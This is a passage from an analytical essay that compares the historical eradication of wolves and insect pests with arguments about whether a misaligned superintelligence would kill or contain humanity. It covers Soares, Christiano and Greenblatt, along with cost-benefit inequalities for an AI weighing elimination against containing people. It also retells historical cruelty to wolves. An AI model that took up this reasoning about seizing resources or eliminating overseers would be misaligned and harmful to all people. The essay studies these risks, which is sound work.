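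President Trump then issued an executive order on 4 September giving Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, 90 days to determine whether gray wolves and Mexican wolves had met the criteria for less protection, according to CP24's *Trump again seeks to remove protections for wolves* (2026). Mexican wolves are a subspecies of gray wolf, and only a few hundred live wild in the American Southwest. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the order tells officials to make it easier to authorize killing predators and to update compensation for ranchers. It presents these measures as help for the national cattle herd, which is at its lowest level in 75 years, but also attributes the herd's decline to drought and wildfire. Defenders of Wildlife replied that wolves account for less than 1% of livestock losses.

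The 90 days ended on 3 December 2026, and Burgum does not seem to have announced a decision by then. On 20 November, George-Griffin (2026) reported in *Gray wolves could soon be removed from endangered species list* that one was coming soon. Even moving wolves from "endangered" to "threatened" could matter more than it once did, because in July the Interior Department cancelled a rule that automatically protected threatened species, according to ABC News' *US cancels automatic protections for imperiled animals as critics warn of extinctions* (2026). Threatened wolves would probably have only the protections that officials wrote specifically for them.

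### Whether the threat had to go first

Governments have often protected a predator only after it was almost or entirely gone, when it no longer killed sheep and politicians had little to lose by protecting it. Sweden protected its wolves after a hunter had killed the last one. Tasmania protected the thylacine in July 1936, and the last known animal died in a Hobart zoo that September. Wolves were gone from nearly all of the American West when Congress passed the Endangered Species Act.

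Coyotes are an exception. They were still killing large numbers of lambs in 1972, and sheep owners strongly opposed the limits on poison. Wolves are another exception, because people deliberately brought them back to Yellowstone and Colorado even though they endanger livestock and earlier generations had worked to remove them.

India banned tiger hunting in 1972 and began setting up reserves the following year, when most of its people were poor and lived in villages. Tigers had become rare, but they were still dangerous, and they still kill dozens of people in most years. India has since allowed their numbers to grow to more than 3,000. A country can therefore choose to protect a predator without being rich or urban, and while the predator is still a threat.

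But the people who chose restraint were seldom in danger themselves. Officials in Delhi protected the tiger, while villagers beside the reserves had to live with it. Urban voters voted to reintroduce wolves to Colorado, and Nixon had no livestock at risk. In each case the threat was still real, but it was small for the people making the decision. Protection weakens when the threat grows or when the people facing it gain more political influence, as has happened in Brussels, Berlin and Washington.

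Protection of wolves has so far weakened enough to allow control, but not eradication. Idaho has allowed very heavy wolf hunting since 2021 and still has about a thousand wolves or more. When Idaho and Montana took over management of their wolves, the terms required each state to keep at least 100, and both aim for 150 to be safe. If numbers fell below the minimum, the federal government could take charge again and stop the hunting. Even ranchers who would like Idaho to have no wolves therefore have a practical reason to keep at least 100.

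## Whether the killers needed hatred

Premise 2 of the pest analogy is that humans need no hatred to remove animals that threaten their interests. Ranchers who want no wolves in Idaho, for example, may hate wolves or may only want to protect their calves. The stronger version of this premise, that hatred played no real part in the campaigns, is hard to defend because Americans often tortured wolves as well as killing them.

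Hatred here means wanting an animal to suffer or die, apart from anything its suffering or death would achieve. A farmer can fear wolves, find rats disgusting, or not care how much his poison hurts without hating the animals in this sense.

### What each motive predicts

If self-interest alone drove a campaign, we would expect people to have killed animals where the animals did damage, or seemed to, using the cheapest method that worked, and to have stopped when further killing cost more than it saved. If hatred drove it, we would expect them to have kept killing past that point and to have gone out of their way to make the animals suffer.

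Cruelty and the pursuit of the last survivors are both easy to misread as signs of hatred. Strychnine kills a wolf in violent convulsions, but ranchers used it because it was cheap and let one man kill many wolves. Cruelty is good evidence of hatred only when the killer spends extra time or money on it, or takes extra risk. Hunting down the last few wolves can also look like spite, but a few survivors can restore the population, so someone who cared only about money might pay a great deal to be rid of them.

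The two motives also mix, and one can produce the other. A farmer who loses his flock to wolves may come to hate them, but he would have wanted them dead even without the hatred. The analogy depends on whether people would have removed the animals without hating them.

### Cruelty beyond need

In the winter of 1814 the naturalist John James Audubon watched an Ohio farmer kill three wolves that he had caught in a pit. The farmer jumped in with a knife, cut the hamstrings of each wolf while it cowered, lifted them out and set his dogs on them, one at a time. Then he shot them. He said he was "paying them off in full". *How the Wolf Became Bad* (Lehman, 2006) retells the story from *Vicious*, Jon Coleman's history of Americans and wolves.

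The farmer had lost nearly all his sheep and a colt that autumn, according to PBS's *Wolf Wars*, so he had good economic reason to kill the wolves. But he could have shot all three from the edge of the pit, which would have been faster and safer than climbing in. He may have wanted his dogs to get used to fighting wolves, but the reason he gave was revenge, and both he and Audubon enjoyed the spectacle.

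Coleman collected many such cases. *Wolf trap* (Ralls, 2005), another review of the book, describes how Americans dragged wolves behind horses, set them on fire, and released some with their mouths and genitals wired shut. They also hid fishhooks in balls of meat. The hooks are weaker evidence of hatred than the wire, because a baited hook is an easy way to kill an animal that the farmer may never see. To wire a wolf's mouth shut, people had to catch it alive and then let it go, which makes no sense as a way of protecting sheep.

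Whole communities took part in "circle hunts", which could be pest control, a party and an act of revenge at once. People surrounded an area, closed in and usually killed every wild animal inside the ring. They often used the bounties on the wolves' heads to pay for a feast. On Christmas Eve 1818, hundreds of people surrounded the woods near Hinckley, Ohio, and trapped seventeen wolves beside a frozen creek. They killed the wolves with muskets, clubs and knives, scalped them, smeared the fat on their own faces and danced around a bonfire through the night.

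Coleman asks why colonists were not satisfied with just killing wolves. Nijhuis quotes part of his answer, "cattle and tall tales", in *Wandering into wolf territory*. Colonists let their livestock wander unguarded into the woods, where wolves ate them, and they had brought frightening wolf stories from Europe. In one favourite tale, a mother throws her baby to the wolves to save a wagon train. Coleman also told an interviewer that settlers felt powerless in a land that had not lived up to its promise, and that killing a wolf was "a way to restore some kind of order" (Guterman, in *Americans' Brutal Near-Extermination of the Wolf*).

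Some colonists knew that the wolves were not hunting people. Historic Ipswich's *Killing Wolves* (2021) quotes John Josselyn, a seventeenth-century traveller in New England, who wrote that nobody had ever known a wolf to attack a man or woman there. Wolves took pigs, goats and calves. Yet Joseph Felt, a nineteenth-century pastor who wrote about the colonists, described the edge of the woods after sunset as very dangerous. Coleman calls the colonists' stories "outrageous lies". That may be fair for Massachusetts, but it would not be for Europe, where wolves had killed thousands of people in France alone.

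Barry Lopez made a more psychological case for hatred in *Of Wolves and Men* (1978). He thought the killing of wolves went well beyond predator control or casual cruelty, and he blamed *theriophobia*, a fear of the beast as an irrational, violent creature. In his view, people feared their own violent nature and projected it onto the wolf. Kirkus Reviews noted that he called his chapter on the slaughter of 1850 to 1900, in which perhaps two million wolves died, "Pogrom". In a passage reproduced in *We Create Wolves*, he wrote that only convention makes people regard a cattle baron's enmity as "agricultural necessity".

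Lopez's explanation is hard to test, because a rancher who feared his own nature and a rancher who feared for his calves would both have put out poison. The period he describes also includes the fur trade. *The History of the Eradication of the Wolf in Montana* (Curnow, 1969) uses "wolfers" mainly for the men who poisoned wolves for their pelts before 1883. These men didn't need a grievance against wolves or a herd to protect, so at least some of the killing that Lopez calls a pogrom was done to sell skins.

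Nobody can say how common torture was, because bounty records show how many heads people turned in but not how the animals died, and a historian looking for cruelty will find the worst cases. Coleman did find from the records that most people who collected bounties in Ohio were farmers who hunted part-time. They killed wolves mainly during spring planting, when farmers were busiest but wolves were easiest to kill. Much of the ordinary killing therefore happened when it took the least effort, as we would expect if the farmers acted out of self-interest. The circle hunts, which best fit hatred, were largely a pastime for winter, when farmers had time to spare.

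### The Custer Wolf

By 1920 salaried federal hunters were killing many of the remaining wolves, and the Department of Agriculture's press office was telling newspapers about it. Its most famous story was about a pale wolf that ranchers around Custer, South Dakota, had blamed for killing cattle since 1911.

*How The Custer Wolf Got The Best Of A Famed Outlaw Hunter* (Dorothy, 2025) describes the hunt for the Custer wolf. Poison, dogs, traps and a closing ring of riders had all failed. A $500 bounty had drawn many hunters, but none had collected it. In March 1920 the Biological Survey sent H. P. Williams, a former cowboy, and told him to stay until the wolf was dead. The wolf watched him from cover and escaped from two of his traps. On 11 October it ran off with a third trap on its foot. Williams followed it for three miles and shot it.

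Dixon Merritt, a government press officer who was also a humorist and poet, wrote the press release, *World's Greatest Animal Criminal Dead* (1921), which is in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service archive. He called the wolf "the master criminal of the animal world", according to Live Science's *The Weird Tale of a Larger-Than-Life Wolf That Outran the Law, Almost*. He wrote that it broke the legs of cattle and bit off their tails for the sake of killing, and he reported a belief that it was avenging its mate, which a hunter had shot in 1916. Hundreds of newspapers used his story. The Sunday Oregonian (1921) described the "fiendishness" of the wolf's instincts and said that it picked out pregnant cows.

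The U.S. Department of Agriculture produced more stories like this. In *Old Three Toes* (1922), a coyote in Oklahoma leads a "hard-boiled" gang, and *The Bear* (1921) is a mock bedtime story about a sheep-killer in Wyoming. Local officials could use similar language seriously. When a wolf pack in Arkansas killed 14 goats in a day, the sheriff and a prosecutor called it murder and appealed for a posse, according to Time's *Two Toes*.

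Merritt's language sounds like hatred, but he wrote it after the wolf was dead, so it cannot have been the reason for the hunt. Money was reason enough to hunt the wolf. USDA put the wolf's damage at $25,000 or more over nine years, or about $2,800 a year. Government hunters earned between $75 and $150 a month and fed their own horses, so seven months of Williams's time cost at most about $1,050. If the damage estimate was right, the hunt paid for itself in less than five months. If ranchers had exaggerated the damage fivefold, it took just under two years, still well within the fifteen more years Williams thought the wolf's teeth would have lasted.

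Having a villain also helped the agency show cattle owners what their taxes paid for. Around 1940 it was still using the Custer Wolf on a poster, with the $25,000 estimate, the failed bounty and the number of wolves the agency's hunters had killed.

Williams seems to have respected the wolf. One of his fellow hunters, George Ostrom, later became an advocate for wolves and helped locate descendants of the wolves they had killed. *The Last Stand of the Pack*, a 1929 book by the conservationist Arthur Carhart and Stanley Young of the Biological Survey, describes nine of the last wolves in Colorado, all of them named. The hunters in the book know that wolves have almost disappeared from the region, and most respect the animals they kill (Schulte, 2018, in a review of *The Last Stand of the Pack*). Coleman describes government hunters standing over the last wolf in an area and mourning it.

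Some of this respect was probably embellished, since a hunter looks better if his opponent is noble. Even so, these hunters are good evidence that people can finish an eradication without hating the animal. They rather admired wolves but killed the survivors because it was their job. They were far more thorough than an Ohio farmer who had killed wolves a century earlier, in 1814, because he wanted to punish them.

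### Stockmen's losses and scientists' doubts

The hunters' own feelings matter less if the people who sent them hated wolves. Curnow attributes American settlers' prejudice to a European tradition of disliking wolves, contempt for the animal's supposed cowardice, and, most important, the damage it did to their livestock.

He also explains how damage could lead to what he calls "pathological hatred". In spring, wolves with pups stay close to the den. They usually make a fresh kill each night, eat the parts they like best and leave the rest. After a month there may be many half-eaten calves in a small area. A rancher who then rode out to check his herd would think wolves had slaughtered them all at once for amusement. Wolves sometimes kill more than they can eat, but Merritt's tales of killing for its own sake may come partly from the same mistake.

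If Curnow is right, much of the hatred came from the losses, and ranchers would have wanted the wolves gone even if they hadn't hated them. He adds that there are few records of Indians taking vengeance on wolves. This fits his explanation, since most of the Plains tribes had no cattle or sheep to lose. But they also told different stories about wolves, so the comparison can't separate the effects of livestock and culture.

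The government justified the killing on economic grounds. In 1922 the U.S. Department of Agriculture told the press that predators had cost stockmen $20 million to $30 million a year before federal hunters began work, and that a year's killing had saved more than $4 million. These estimates are as weak as the department's other figures. By then, sales of skins had brought the treasury a total of $283,000. The department's methods are better evidence of its motives. It explained that "spectacular" hunts with large bands of men, guns and dogs had largely given way to traps and poison, which were quieter and more effective. The department was glad to make this change, though people who hated wolves might have missed the spectacle.

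The Biological Survey also had little reason to hate wildlife. It began in 1885 as a research office, and while its hunters killed wolves, other employees guarded birds on federal refuges (Mastroni 2012, *The Conflicted Mission of the United States Bureau of Biological Survey*). Many of its members came to doubt their assumptions about nature, and by the mid-1920s outside scientists were openly criticizing the predator campaign. Ranchers supported the killing but often opposed the refuges. The Survey chose which animals to protect and which to kill largely according to what the animals ate and who complained about them.

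Interest also explains fairly well where wolves disappeared. Coleman writes that federal hunters cleared them from every part of the temperate United States where people could raise "a marketable plant or animal". The main survivors lived in the forests of northern Minnesota, which is poor country for cattle. Yellowstone is harder to explain, because rangers killed the wolves there even though nobody ranched in the park. But the rangers valued the elk and deer that wolves ate, and wolves could leave the park and reach livestock nearby.

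But if "interest" covers not only wanting more elk but also the satisfaction of seeing a wolf dead, the claim that interest drove the killing could never be wrong. The claim is worth making only if "interest" excludes revenge and means something that the animal's absence would bring about, such as more calves or more elk.

Several historians, including Donald Worster and Michael Robinson, argue that the Survey destroyed wolves and coyotes needlessly. They may be right, but needless killing doesn't by itself show hatred. Ranchers who overestimated their losses and an agency that wanted to keep its funding would have killed too many predators even without ill will. The same is true of the thylacine, which seemed a possible counterexample to the stronger version of premise 2. Tasmanians were hostile to it, but shepherds would have needed an excuse for missing sheep even if they had felt nothing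 toward the animal they blamed.

Self-interest does not explain well why hostility lasts after the damage has gone. Soon after biologists released wolves in Yellowstone in 1995, a hunter shot one, and a few local people cheered and called him a hero. The region had only a few dozen wolves then, and a conservation group was paying for the livestock they killed. Coleman argues that Americans built their hatred into stories and rituals that could outlast the conditions that produced them. This seems right, and it means that the strongest version of the claim, that hatred played no real part, is false for wolves.

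### Insects and the outcome of campaigns

Eradicating the screwworm took years of breeding and releasing sterile flies, and the people who did it don't seem to have needed to hate the fly. Edward Knipling worked on it as a technical problem, though ranchers must have loathed what the maggots did to their animals. George Strode backed the attack on Sardinia's mosquitoes because he wanted to know whether eradication was possible. L. O. Howard, who had long headed the federal Bureau of Entomology, wrote mostly about food when he made the case for fighting insects in *The Insect Menace* (1931). He thought the greatest of all wastes was feeding "increasing hordes of insect crop-enemies".

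One weakness in the comparison with wolves is that people may have refrained from cruelty to insects only because it is unrewarding. A mosquito has no expressive face, a person rarely meets the same one twice, and nobody could enjoy watching it suffer. Kaebnick and colleagues also suspected that a dislike of parasites makes people readier to eradicate screwworms. Still, disgust at a maggot is very different from the Ohio farmer's desire for revenge, and the insect campaigns were as determined as any campaign against wolves.

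Comparing several animals gives a rough idea of how much hatred contributed. The second column is a judgement from the surviving accounts.

| Animal | Signs of hatred | Damage to people's interests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, United States | Strong | Real, often exaggerated | Almost gone from the lower 48 states by 1950 |
| Coyote, United States | Fairly strong | Real, mostly to sheep | Survived and spread |
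| Thylacine, Tasmania | Fairly strong | Probably slight | Extinct |
| Sparrow, China | Few before the campaign | Ate grain, but also insects | Nearly eliminated in two years |
| Screwworm, United States | Few | Heavy | Eradicated by 1966, back in 2026 |
| Malaria mosquito, Sardinia | Few | Severe | Scarce, but survived |

How fast an animal breeds and how easily people can reach it explain the outcomes of these six cases much better than how much people hated it. Ranchers detested coyotes and could not get rid of them, while Chinese officials, who objected to sparrows mainly because they ate grain, came close to eliminating them. Six cases are too few to prove anything, and hatred may have affected how eagerly people joined in. But if all hostility to wolves had vanished in 1915, cattle owners would still have asked Congress for hunters, and wolves would still have been easier to exterminate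 than coyotes.

### From pests to people

Wartime propagandists described human enemies as pests. Russell (2001), in *War and Nature*, argues that pest control and chemical warfare in the United States helped each other grow between the First World War and the early 1960s, through shared ideas, shared technology and cooperation between institutions.

Technology moved in both directions between war and pest control. After the First World War, the army's Chemical Warfare Service was unpopular and in danger of losing its funding. Researchers had begun studying war gases as insecticides during the war, and the Service now developed and publicized this use, partly to present itself as a "Chemical Peace Service". Entomologists also began using airplanes, which had advanced during the war. In the 1950s the army acquired a nerve gas that apparently came out of insecticide research.

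During the First World War, one entomologist described the insects eating American crops as "fifty billion German allies", according to In These Times' *Beating Swords into Plowshares, Poison Gas into Pesticides*. Howard called for war on insects and for more money for his bureau. Russell explains that entomologists were trying to change the view that insects were trivial, which made their profession seem trivial too. Comparing insects to enemy soldiers made both the insects and the profession seem more important.

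Propagandists drew enemies as insects because people already looked down on insects, and the comparison made the enemy seem contemptible and his extermination seem natural. In 1945 an American magazine for Marines printed a cartoon of a Japanese louse with the mock-Latin name "Louseous Japanicas". Nazi propaganda compared Jews to vermin, and at Auschwitz the SS murdered people with Zyklon B, a pesticide made to kill lice and other pests.

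Hatred was plentiful in these cases. Governments at war worked hard to persuade their citizens that other people were contemptible, which nobody has to do before eradicating screwworms. The cartoons would have served little purpose if concern for security had been enough to make killing people feel like killing lice. Propaganda has other uses, such as selling war bonds, so it doesn't prove that soldiers would otherwise have refused to fight, but it does suggest that governments expected some reluctance.

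### Whether the victims counted

That reluctance is the main reason for caution about premise 2. Most people already gave wolves, rats and mosquitoes little moral standing, meaning that they saw little or nothing wrong in killing them. A simple way to put the point is that someone will kill when

B > C + M

B is what the killer gains from the death, C is the effort and expense of killing, and M is the killer's moral reluctance to kill that kind of creature. Hatred can raise B, because revenge is satisfying, and contempt can lower M. M is about zero for a mosquito, so a modest benefit and a cheap insecticide are enough without hatred. But M is normally enormous for a human being, and we would learn almost nothing about how large B has to be when M is large from even a thousand campaigns against animals with an M near zero.

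Attitudes to poison show the difference. In 1899 an international conference at The Hague adopted a declaration against projectiles that spread poison gas, and 27 nations accepted it. The United States did not, but after the First World War both its army and its public rejected gas warfare. Around the same time, the Department of Agriculture proudly told newspapers that its hunters had put out more than 1.2 million poisoned baits in a year. Hardly anyone would have called killing a wolf murder, even though the Arkansas sheriff could use that word for a wolf's killing of goats.

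M varies between animals and has risen for some of them. In 1972 it was higher for eagles than for coyotes, which is partly why poisoned eagles did so much to bring about Nixon's ban. It was also above zero for at least some of the hunters who admired the last wolves, but they still killed them for a monthly wage, so a little reluctance evidently doesn't protect animals much. However, regretting a wolf's death is very far from believing that killing it is murder.

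A defender of the analogy could reply that governments have often killed people for the sake of security, including people they recognized as people. In the Second World War, American bombers burned Japanese cities, and some of the men who planned the raids may have felt no hatred for anyone living there. This suggests that a large enough B can outweigh even a large M. The reply is serious, but its evidence comes from war, in which both sides were already killing each other and had been exposed to propaganda for years, and the eradication of wolves and mosquitoes does not add to that evidence.

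How much this matters for AI depends on the kind of machine one imagines. Writers who expect a misaligned superintelligence to kill people usually assume that it would give human lives no weight. If so, its M for people is zero, like a farmer's for flies, and the pest campaigns are a fair comparison. They support the claim that such a machine would not need to hate anyone, but they are not evidence that its M would be zero, and the argument depends mostly on that assumption. If a superintelligence had even a fraction of the ordinary human reluctance to kill people, the eradication of the screwworm would be a poor guide to what it would do.

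## Would a superintelligence eliminate humans or contain them?

An AI that placed no value on human lives would still need a reason to kill people. Western sheep owners placed no value on coyotes, but tolerated them because exterminating them would have been too expensive. An AI that saw people as a danger could likewise settle for containing them. Much would depend on the resources each option required.

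### Soares's two reasons

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares mainly argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them for resources. He says it would do this even though the rest of the universe holds vastly more, because it could mine asteroids as well. It would take the energy in living things whenever that yielded more energy than collecting it used, and it would take the Sun's energy too. Even a small head start could be valuable, because distant galaxies are receding and each delay puts some of them permanently out of reach.

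His other reason is that people might build a rival superintelligence. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asks. He thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring them well enough to stop every attempt, especially since they would try to evade the monitoring.

Only the argument about rivals resembles pest removal. An AI that took the Sun's energy would kill an isolated tribe in the Amazon as surely as a team of chip designers, whether or not either had threatened it. An AI worried about rivals would have little to fear from the tribe, though the tribe's descendants might learn to make chips, much as ten surviving goats can eventually repopulate an island.

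An AI worried about rivals could also remove humans' technology instead of killing them. A commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that humans have changed little biologically in 200,000 years and that eight billion cavemen would not soon build a superintelligence. Removing the technology would be like repairing Baltimore's cellars instead of poisoning its rats. But the commenter conceded that the result might be just as bad for most people, because they depend on global supply chains.

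Another commenter doubted that human-built rivals would threaten a superintelligence for long. It would be far better than people at building the next superintelligence, so it would have more to fear from its own successors. On this view, people are a serious threat only during the transition, before the AI is fully dominant.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Sparing people would set the AI back mainly through delay, since industrial growth at full speed would wreck their habitat, and keeping the Earth liveable might take about a month longer. He also thought that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from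 humanity much lower than one in a billion.

A trillionth of the human economy is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on many things they care about only slightly.

A rough calculation supports him. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people use 800 billion watts, or about two quadrillionths of the Sun's output. Growing food wastes most of the sunlight that falls on a field, and guards would need power too. Even if these raised the energy needed a thousandfold, it would be only two trillionths of the Sun's output. Another commenter argued that several superintelligent AI police for each person would use little energy compared with the person's own body.

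However, these fractions apply to an AI that already controls the Sun's energy output. For an AI confined to the Earth, 800 billion watts is about 4% of the energy humanity now produces, and that excludes the energy needed to grow food and guard the humans.

If sparing people takes as few resources as Christiano thinks, an AI that cared about them even a little would spare them, but one that mildly disliked them might not. Christiano expected AI minds to be messy and saw many ways they might come to care a little about people. He still thought an AI takeover had roughly a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

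Christiano thought the most likely reason for AIs to kill people was conflict between powerful AIs, in which growing a few days faster could decide who won. He also worried that AIs might have preferences that happened to be incompatible with human survival, and that weak AIs might kill people because they could not otherwise be sure people were harmless. The worry about weak AIs is the closest to pest removal. He thought the advantage of killing people would be negligible for very powerful AIs.

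Soares answered that his essay was only about an AI with no concern for people, and that he had not thought much about the details beyond that. He expected a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would leave little time for the conflicts Christiano feared. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but it might replace people with an altered version it liked better, which Soares would count as killing them. He and Christiano therefore disagree more about whether an AI would want to spare humanity than about how many resources that would take.

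### How the choice changes as the AI grows stronger

Suppose first that an AI wants only to be safe from people. Eliminating them is the cheaper choice when

C < K + p × L

C is the cost of eliminating everyone, including the damage people would do by fighting back. K is the cost of monitoring, restricting or guarding against them for as long as they exist. p is the chance that they defeat these measures or build a rival anyway, and L is what the AI would then lose.

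The invented figures below are shares of everything the AI has, and they assume that it would lose all of it.

| AI's strength compared with humanity's | C | K | p | K + p × L | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About equal | 60% | 10% | 30% | 40% | Leaving people alive |
| Clearly greater | 10% | 8% | 10% | 18% | Elimination |
| Vastly greater | 0.000002% | 0.000001% | 0.000002% | 0.000003% | Elimination, barely |

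An AI about as strong as humanity would risk too much by attacking. A clearly stronger AI could win but would still have something to fear from humans, so it would gain the most from eliminating them. A vastly stronger AI would save only a hundred-millionth of its resources by killing everyone, so any reluctance that outweighed this saving would stop it.

A more capable AI could eliminate people more easily, but it could also monitor, restrict or avoid them more easily. Greater capability alone therefore doesn't make elimination more likely, since that also depends on which becomes easier faster. If humans invented a way to kill whole schools of jellyfish at once, they might well use it only on the few jellyfish that got near swimmers.

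This is a good answer to anyone who argues that a superintelligence would exterminate humans simply because it could. It doesn't show that a superintelligence would be likely to avoid humans, because humans might build a second superintelligence, while jellyfish can't build anything that threatens humanity. Even an AI that avoided people would endanger them if it took the Sun for its own use.

The more damage people could do in a war, the higher C is, which deters an AI from attacking. But if people could also strike first, p is higher, which gives the AI a reason to attack. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) treats this as a security dilemma. Humans choose whether to trust an AI or try to shut it down, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. There can be one stable outcome in which both hold back and another in which each attacks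 because it expects the other to. If the AI has enough to gain by seizing control, only the violent outcome is stable.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) recommends preserving people's ability to make AI worse off, because they will have no other leverage once AI no longer needs their work. That seems sensible for powers that people can use only in retaliation, and riskier for those they could use first. The leverage also shrinks as AI's output grows. $1 trillion of damage would be 10% of a year's output for an AI producing $10 trillion a year, but only 0.01% for one producing $10,000 trillion.

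Safety is only part of the choice. If G is what the AI gains by using the resources people need, and M is again the reluctance to kill, it eliminates them when

C + M < K + p × L + G

As the AI grows stronger, C, K and p can all shrink towards zero, but G need not, because a month's delay in reaching the stars loses the AI a similar share of the universe however safe it is. The threat from humans therefore matters most for an AI only moderately stronger than they are. For a vastly stronger AI, the choice between eliminating and containing humans depends mainly on G and M, and only Soares's resource argument still applies.

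### People as a source of income

The inequality leaves out anything useful that living people might do for the AI. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that their output could protect them even from an AI that gave their welfare no weight. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, imagines an AI that wants zinc and faces people who own it but cannot resist or escape. The AI can take everything at once, after which people have little reason to produce more, or it can take a share each year, as a ruler taxes subjects. Taxing pays at least as well when

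δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

S is the zinc the AI gets by taking everything in the first year, s is the smaller amount it gets each year after that, T is the yearly tax, and δ is the value of next year's zinc relative to this year's. If S is 100 tonnes, s is 10 and T is 40, the AI prefers taxing when δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to pass this test because a digital system has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. Some researchers have proposed making AIs short-sighted so that they are less inclined to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, since an impatient AI has more reason to take everything now.

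But this argument holds only if the AI needs people's zinc. Soares notes that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and he expects an AI to replace people once it can rearrange their atoms into something more useful. Thompson answers with comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than people at mining, it might leave the mining to them and use its own computing for harder problems. Mohseni replies that to be worth keeping, people must add more than they use up, and growing a miner's food takes land and sunlight that could be used to run machines.

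A more patient AI therefore has more reason to keep people only if they produce more than keeping them uses. Suppose they produce 3 units a year for the AI and keeping them uses 1. At a discount rate of 5%, keeping them is worth 2 ÷ 0.05, or 40 units. At 1%, the rate of a more patient AI, it is worth 200. If they produce 1 unit and keeping them uses 3, the AI loses 40 units at 5% and 200 at 1%, so a more patient AI has more reason to eliminate them.

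### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected about 50% of living people to die if misaligned AIs had seized effectively all power, and he put the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25%. He described the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a description of experts' doom probabilities as "their gut feeling".

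Greenblatt sees three ways people might die. AIs might kill them to take or keep power. Industrial growth might make the Earth uninhabitable, and AIs might not care enough to protect people. Or AIs might actively want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Taking or keeping power | About 25% of people on average | 5% |
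| Industrial growth | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| A wish to kill or transform people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |

The figures for taking or keeping power apply only if industrial growth has not already killed everyone. Together, the three causes give roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expected about 35% of people to die, which adds about 26 percentage points and brings the total expected share of people who die to about half.

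Killing people to keep power is the cause of extinction most like pest removal. Greenblatt estimates that industrial growth is three times as likely to cause extinction as the whole struggle for power, so in his view extinction would most likely be a by-product of that growth.

His estimate for industrial growth depends on AIs caring at least slightly about humans. Like Christiano, he thought that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's growth by less than a month and use less than a billionth of its eventual resources. He gave an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to accept this. He allowed a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for instance because the AIs were impatient or racing one another. That leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that AIs have slight concern for humans and that it is enough to keep people alive. He raised this a little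 because some AIs might care much more, or might not want to grow fast.

Greenblatt thought that an AI might spare people even if it did not care about them, because aliens or other beings that cared about human survival might reward it for doing so. This includes "acausal" trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. Asked how much of his optimism came from trade, he suggested perhaps 60%, with the rest coming from the AI's own preferences. Nobody knows whether such trading partners exist or would reward an AI for sparing people, so this is a weak basis for a number as high as 85%. In a 2023 comment on Soares's essay, Greenblatt had written that "it seems totally insane to depend on this".

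His estimates have also changed. In that earlier comment he put the chance of extinction after a takeover at about one in three, and he later added that this was too high. After other researchers criticized the 2025 notes, he became more pessimistic again, raising the chance that industrial growth would kill most people from about 25% to perhaps 35%. These estimates are judgements, and he revised them after more thought rather than because of any experiment.

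### Whether slight concern would be enough

In the forum discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a commenter argued that an AI could prefer a world with people in it and still not give up a hundred billion stars to get it. A billionth of the reachable universe may be an entire galaxy. The commenter compared the AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, and who therefore spends the whole fruit budget on peaches instead of setting aside 1% for apples.

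Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of concern. Suppose an AI can reach a billion galaxies and must give up one to spare humanity. Christiano's argument works if the AI sets aside a hundred-millionth of its resources for human survival, because that share is ten galaxies. The argument fails if the AI puts each galaxy to the use it values most. It then spares humanity only if it values humanity more than anything else it could do with that one galaxy, no matter how many others it has.

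Mohseni's model describes an AI more like the second. Suppose it gives weight α to people's welfare and 1 − α to its own goal. Sparing people costs it an amount g of its goal and gives them a benefit b. It is willing to do so when αb is at least (1 − α)g, which means that

α ≥ g ÷ (g + b)

The AI has to give people half the weight if g equals b, and 99% if g is 99 times b. Mohseni argues that the required weight approaches 100% as the AI becomes more capable, provided that its goals are insatiable, so that each further unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to it than to people. A smaller weight is enough if its goals are limited, or if technology reduces what people need as fast as the AI's own uses grow. Mohseni's standard is also higher than survival, since people must be at least as well off as they were before AI.

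Greenblatt thinks the more generous kind of concern is fairly natural, because people have it. He says that even people who try to maximize the total good mostly wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Other commenters replied that he was generalizing from a single example. They argued that minds that developed differently might want different things, and that an AI that respected the wishes of weaker beings would already have most of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve.

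Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky give a fuller version of this answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, which accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that even if an AI cared a little about humans, its other preferences would interfere. People who want to preserve nature might still edit out the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that cause agony, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise make changes to it. It could also grant wishes so literally that people soon destroyed themselves, or decide that all animals count almost equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

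They also doubt that learning from human writing would make an AI care about people in the right way. *If AIs are trained on human data*, also written for the book, argues that an AI can learn what people mean by "love" and "kindness" without coming to want those things.

The examples are persuasive evidence that concern could easily go wrong, but weaker evidence of how often it would. An AI that changed the world as cautiously as Kaebnick's group proposed for the screwworm would leave most people alone. The two sides disagree about whether a superintelligence would be that cautious, and neither can yet test its view on one.

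### Why some estimates are higher

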